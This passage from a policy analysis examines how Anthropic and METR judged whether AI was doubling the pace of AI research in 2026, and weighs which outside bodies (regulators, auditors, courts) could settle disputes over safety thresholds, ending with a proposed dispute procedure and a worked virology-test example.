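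The 80% figure complicates the measurement because the July policy has a second baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other improvements alone would have raised it to 1.18. Measured against that baseline, the acceleration is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double what the company could have achieved without AI.

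Anthropic had therefore arguably reached the threshold in October when measured against past progress, but was arguably well short of it when measured against a world without AI. The requirement that AI account for "a substantial part" of the doubling favors the first reading. But a rule that names two baselines should state whether progress has to double relative to both.

Reports of individual productivity are a poor substitute for either comparison. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase in code implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa is a METR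 researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why such figures should be much larger than the acceleration in progress. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute, and AI researchers mainly speed up the first. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, algorithms improve with the square root of the labor that goes into them. These assumptions can be combined in one formula:

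pace = s × √labor + (1 − s)

Here s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and labor is how many times faster researchers work. If s is one half, doubling the researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by only about 20%, and they would have to work nine times as fast to double it. Cotra puts the requirement at between four and nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

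That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and a different assumption about how much experiments depend on computing power would change Cotra's answer considerably. The formula is more useful for showing the risk of choosing the wrong indicator. If a rule's threshold were a doubling of researchers' output, a company could cross it while its models were improving only a fifth faster than before.

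### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new research threshold first among the policy changes since the previous report. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident because its best task tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

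In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

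The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The method's uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 gap, so the indicator could not show which side of the threshold the company was on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of July 15, the last date the Risk Report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

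These views are compatible because they concern dates almost four months apart, and the estimates rose in between. The researchers were also judging which side of the line was more likely, while METR was reviewing whether a crossing was plausible. If Anthropic had applied the "cannot rule out" standard it used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the sentence in its private report would have been enough to trigger the threshold in August. The July wording sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself, so the same evidence could support either decision.

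Outsiders had little chance of resolving the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that he shared many of its conclusions. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models and could disclose where redactions affected its findings, so its judgment deserves more weight than the company's alone. But someone who doubts the 80% estimate cannot examine the reasons for it.

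### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its stock market listing. In the original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic disclosed that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, adds that Anthropic had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

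In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. It was still assessing the data and the implications of the decision.

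A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The system card is consistent with the next day's statement, because a company can expect its pace to double without any current model being responsible for the whole change. The two documents would still confuse anyone who assumed that a threshold in a safety policy always describes a model.

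### Why Anthropic relied on expectations

Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they are meant to reveal. The capability index lags because a new model raises the trend only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, when the model may already be helping to build its successor. Public reporting adds more delay. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the risk reports' coverage ends about a month before publication, and METR's review of the August report came out almost four months after the last date it covered.

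Acceleration makes every delay more harmful. If capabilities are improving at twice the old rate, a four-month delay allows as much progress as eight months used to. A threshold that required a year of doubled progress in the index would therefore take effect well after the conditions it was meant to detect had arisen.

Leading indicators, such as scores for models still in development, the share of research tasks that AI completes, or forecasts for the next model, give earlier warning but are less closely tied to the outcome. METR had recommended in May that Anthropic report more of them. They are also the figures a company most wants to keep from competitors. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe, and Zinner points out that the filing omits which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

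Anthropic was probably right to act on expectations, because the alternatives would have taken longer and it admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. But a developer that relies on expectations can decide either way, and no one can prove it wrong. Anthropic used its expectations to declare that it had crossed the threshold, but a company with more to lose could use an equally private forecast to put off such a declaration. A similar rule could require the developer to give a regulator dated forecasts of specific figures, such as the next model's index score. The regulator could keep the forecasts confidential and compare them with the results later, to see over time whether the developer's expectations deserved any weight.

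### What the determination required

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have required the company to strengthen its security and pause training until it had done so. The finding in November 2026 led to no pause. Zinner describes what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold. It would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models, a plan it calls "eyes on everything". It would also carry out ambitious security research and systematically assess its models' alignment by examining their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. It aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Its risk reports would describe progress on these plans, subject to outside review.

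The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down in September, naming AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Asking everyone to slow down while continuing at full speed is consistent with the company's argument about unilateral pauses. But that argument also means that the threshold cannot produce the slowdown Amodei thinks the danger calls for unless competitors or governments act too.

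Monitoring and security research are reasonable consequences for a finding this uncertain. They do users little harm if the forecast proves wrong, and detailed records of how AI contributes to research would make the next determination easier to check. In that respect, Anthropic matched the consequence to the evidence better than its 2025 policy would have. The weakness is that the consequences are mostly plans and aims. An outsider could check whether the company had started recording its development work, but would struggle to show that its security research was not "ambitious" enough. The same vagueness would make it hard for California to show that the company had violated its own framework.

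The determination also did not start a fixed timetable. Anthropic promised further reports and said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages as of November 12. The latest dated entry on the policy page was the August risk report, so the change to preserve human control that Anthropic was considering on November 2 had not yet appeared there.

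## Settling disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

In both 2026 decisions, the company that built the models also tested them, interpreted the results and decided whether they had crossed its own threshold. Critics objected and METR published its own estimate, but nobody outside could make either company reach a finding or reverse one. A legal threshold needs someone outside the company with that power, because the developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose from a finding that the model crossed the threshold.

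### The cost of declaring a crossing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy could have required it to pause training if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision of the policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have badly damaged the company, and in Karnofsky's view it would have done the public little visible good, because the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to slow down. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this incentive to declare models below the thresholds among the company's justifications for changing the policy.

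The pressure matters most when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models had sometimes approached a threshold, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether they had passed it. A company would have to lie to deny a clear result, but it can get the answer it prefers from an unclear one if honest employees resolve each doubt in its favor.

Anthropic's remedy was to reduce the consequences. Karnofsky argues that a company can describe its risks more honestly if no conclusion forces it to stop. Anthropic's declaration in November, which required no pause, fits this argument, although its models had also improved since February. But an honest declaration may then change very little. Williams and Freund worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release will cause less alarm than a pause would. They also explain why it would not have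 solved the problem to keep the pause but excuse Anthropic from it when competitors were less careful. Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk.

Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way, but still wants them to honor a threshold even when crossing it seems not to matter, because people rushing to release a model will find excuses for crossing it.

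The alternative to weaker consequences is to take the final decision away from the developer. A regulator can still usually accept the developer's declaration of a crossing without a second opinion when making it goes against the developer's interest, but a denial should need confirmation from someone else.

### What outsiders can see

The opposite worry is that an outside judge will know too little. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was less definite than the public version about how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. In November, METR could reach its own conclusion because it had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A court or scientific committee with only the published documents could not have checked that conclusion.

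To guard against excessive redaction, Anthropic's policy requires an independent reviewer to examine some risk reports and judge whether the redactions materially change their conclusions. The requirement applies if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", but Anthropic decides whether the report meets these conditions. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams, so a company reluctant to declare that capability would also avoid the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

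Access that depends on permission can also disappear. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, the company's chief executive committed it to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been in good faith, but a tester in this position cannot promise the public that it will have access to the next model.

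Expertise is harder to supply by law, because auditors would need the evaluation methods that the Institute for Security and Technology found missing. Anthropic has defended its limited use of outside review by saying that no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organizations by committing to use them.

The available experts often depend on the companies. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that METR gets early access to models and free computing from the developers it works with. It also argues that CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, is not independent of industry influence. A developer could therefore punish an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model. Depending on developers doesn't make the experts' findings wrong, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in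 public counts in its favor.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Full, if staff are candid | Low | Days | Over its own company only |
| A reviewer the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, because the company can hire someone else | Weeks or months | None |
| An accredited auditor | Whatever the law or the accrediting body requires | Better, if the company cannot choose or dismiss it | Months | Little, beyond refusing to certify |
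| A standing scientific committee | Whatever the regulator shares | High, but dependent on who appoints the members | Months | None, though a law can make officials answer its advice |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High from companies, lower from politicians | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Strong |
| A court | Evidence that the parties submit | Highest | Months or years | Strongest, but only if someone sues |

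These ratings are judgments about typical cases, and a statute can change most of them. For example, METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic and published a week later. An auditor with a legal right to the same records might have been faster, because it would not have had to negotiate for them.

The board is the weakest judge of whether a threshold has been crossed, but requiring its approval is useful because directors who sign a decision cannot later blame it on the testing team. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before a company deploys a model above a certain capability level. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and the trust when its case for going ahead rests partly on adding little risk to what competitors have already created.

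Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A legislature could go further by having the regulator assign the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

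A scientific committee is better suited to deciding whether a test is valid than whether one model has failed it. It can consider validity over several months, and the answer will apply to many models. A new EPA Administrator replaced the agency's air quality committee and received different advice, which suggests that members should serve fixed, staggered terms.

Courts are poor at measuring AI capabilities, but they can check whether a regulator followed its own rule and explained its decision. The most workable arrangement is for an outside tester to measure the model, a regulator to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and a court to review that decision.

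### The powers that exist

According to Martino Lena, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. Under Article 93, it can request safeguards once its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, a lower standard than proof that the model is dangerous. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

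Martino Lena complains that the Commission's AI Office has to enforce definitions that developers largely write. When OpenAI's Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero in their biology study. Each choice risks a different error, and better science would not show that either choice is correct. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each developer has to record what it chose and why. Comparing the records would expose outliers, but the Office would still need its own scoring rule to settle a dispute over a particular model.

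The US federal government has acted quickly but without a published standard. ML Strategies explains that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the government had barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction was so complex that the company suspended both models for every customer, according to the Cato Institute.

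The government issued the order under its export control powers because of an alleged vulnerability in Fable. LawAI leaves open whether the danger justified the order, but criticizes the government for using powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

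The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August, senators requested the standards for deciding when a model's risk warrants restrictions (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the review framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

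These cases show that a government can restrict a model within days, which no audit or court case could do. But a developer cannot effectively contest a finding without knowing what evidence would have changed it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treated similar models alike.

State laws leave it to the developer to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need a stronger evaluation system to verify companies' claims. Audits in Illinois will be annual, so an auditor may not discover that a developer misapplied its threshold until the developer has replaced the model. Demand for auditors may soon rise sharply, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire one.

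### The proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published the same month, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

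| Law or proposal | Who judges the model | Standard | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission, after its own evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer | The developer's own framework | The steps in that framework, with fines for not following it |
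| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations test, and the government can intervene | No binding federal safety standards | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations test, and the government approves | The developer must obtain approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government | A blocked release, or an emergency order to halt |
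| Microsoft's proposal | Government testers, alongside the company and outside assessors | Standards set by governments | Graduated measures, up to limits on computing power |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had the least definite standard, defining acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the decision rule of comparing C with L, this standard is weak when the developer supplies the estimates, because optimism about the benefits could justify almost any model. The July text's triggers for reporting were clearer. A developer would have had 72 hours to report events such as unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been harmed. It is easier to establish that such an event happened than to agree on a model's capability, so a report would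 give a regulator grounds to open a dispute without waiting for the developer to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, because a model without approval would stay unreleased. Developers would therefore lose the advantage they get from delay when a regulator must prove danger. But requiring approval for release would not by itself cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

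The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger". The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That would turn the dispute over Anthropic's pace of research into a legal one. METR's reasonable estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The law would have to specify the index, the baseline and the standard of proof before anyone could enforce such a limit.

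Timing is another problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could have its strongest power without the regular testing that would help justify using it. The Fable order is an example of what can happen in that situation.

Microsoft wants legislation to establish the government's powers in advance and have the government use them in steps, starting with requests for information and further tests. It argues that governments can draw on industry expertise as long as they keep control of the important decisions. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about expertise if the people advising on a model's result do not work for its developer or a competitor.

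### A procedure for disputes

A legislature could add the following procedure to any of these proposals. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Interim restriction.** If the developer or an independent tester finds a crossing, the developer limits the model to vetted users, including inside the company. A finding by the developer that there was no crossing does not lift the restriction.
2. **Disclosure of reasons.** Within 14 days, each side gives the regulator its full results, its scoring choices and the evidence against its conclusion. Each also publishes a summary. If it redacts anything, the regulator states whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.
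3. **Second test.** Within another 30 days, a tester chosen by the regulator runs a test aimed at the reason for the disagreement. The developer pays but has no say in who runs it.
4. **Deadline.** The regulator decides within 60 days of the first finding. If it does not, the restriction lapses, but the clock stops while the developer owes it documents or access.
5. **Appeal.** Someone who took no part in the decision hears an appeal within 30 days, and a court can review the result. The restriction continues during the appeal unless the court suspends it.
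6. **Expiry.** A finding of a crossing lasts 12 months. The regulator can renew it only after reviewing current evidence.

If an interim restriction lapses when the regulator misses its deadline for a decision, a dangerous model could be left unrestricted. Without an automatic lapse, though, the regulator could keep the restriction in place indefinitely by never deciding, and the developer would have no decision to appeal.

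The interim restriction could be stricter, depending on how much the regulator trusts the developer's own tests. The earlier worked example started with a 5% chance that the model was dangerous and used tests that were right 90% of the time. If the developer's test is negative and an equally reliable, independent one is positive, the results cancel out and the chance stays at 5%. That is high enough to justify limiting access but not withholding the model, which requires a chance of about 7%.

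Now suppose pressure to clear the model leads the developer's testers to miss 40% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The same two results then imply a 17% chance that the model is dangerous, which is enough to withhold it. Regulators could estimate how often the testers actually miss dangerous models by having outsiders retest a sample of the models the developer has cleared.

### A split verdict

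Suppose a law uses the virology indicator from the model clause, with a level of 45%. A developer tests a new model on 250 unpublished problems and reports a score of 40%. The assigned auditor uses the same problems and reports 48%. The developer had planned to release the model that week, but it can now offer the model only to vetted users because of the auditor's finding.

Two weeks later, the disclosures show that the testers agree about what the model did. It solved 100 problems, failed 130 and refused to answer 20. The developer counted the refusals as failures, and the auditor counted them as successes, so repeating the test would be pointless. The testers still don't know how many of the 20 problems the model could have solved. It would need 13 of them to reach the level.

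The regulator has a third tester give those 20 problems to a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. If this version solved 10 of them, the total would be 110, or 44%. The regulator would lift the restriction, and the public would have lost access for up to two months because of a false alarm.

Suppose instead that it solves 15, for a total of 115, or 46%. The regulator finds that the model has reached the level, so the law presumes that it substantially helps novices. The developer appeals, arguing that a 250-problem test has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the model's true score could be below 45%. The argument is statistically sound but fails, because the presumption is based on the measured score and the developer must rebut it. The developer would have had a better case if the retraining had also taught the model virology and not only stopped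 its refusals.

The developer can still pay for a laboratory trial. If the trial rules out a doubling of novices' success, the restriction ends early. If the trial is inconclusive, the restriction continues until the finding expires, and the regulator must then retest the model or let the restriction lapse. Meanwhile, the regulator's staff should amend the guidance to specify how testers score refusals, so that the next developer and auditor do not repeat the dispute.
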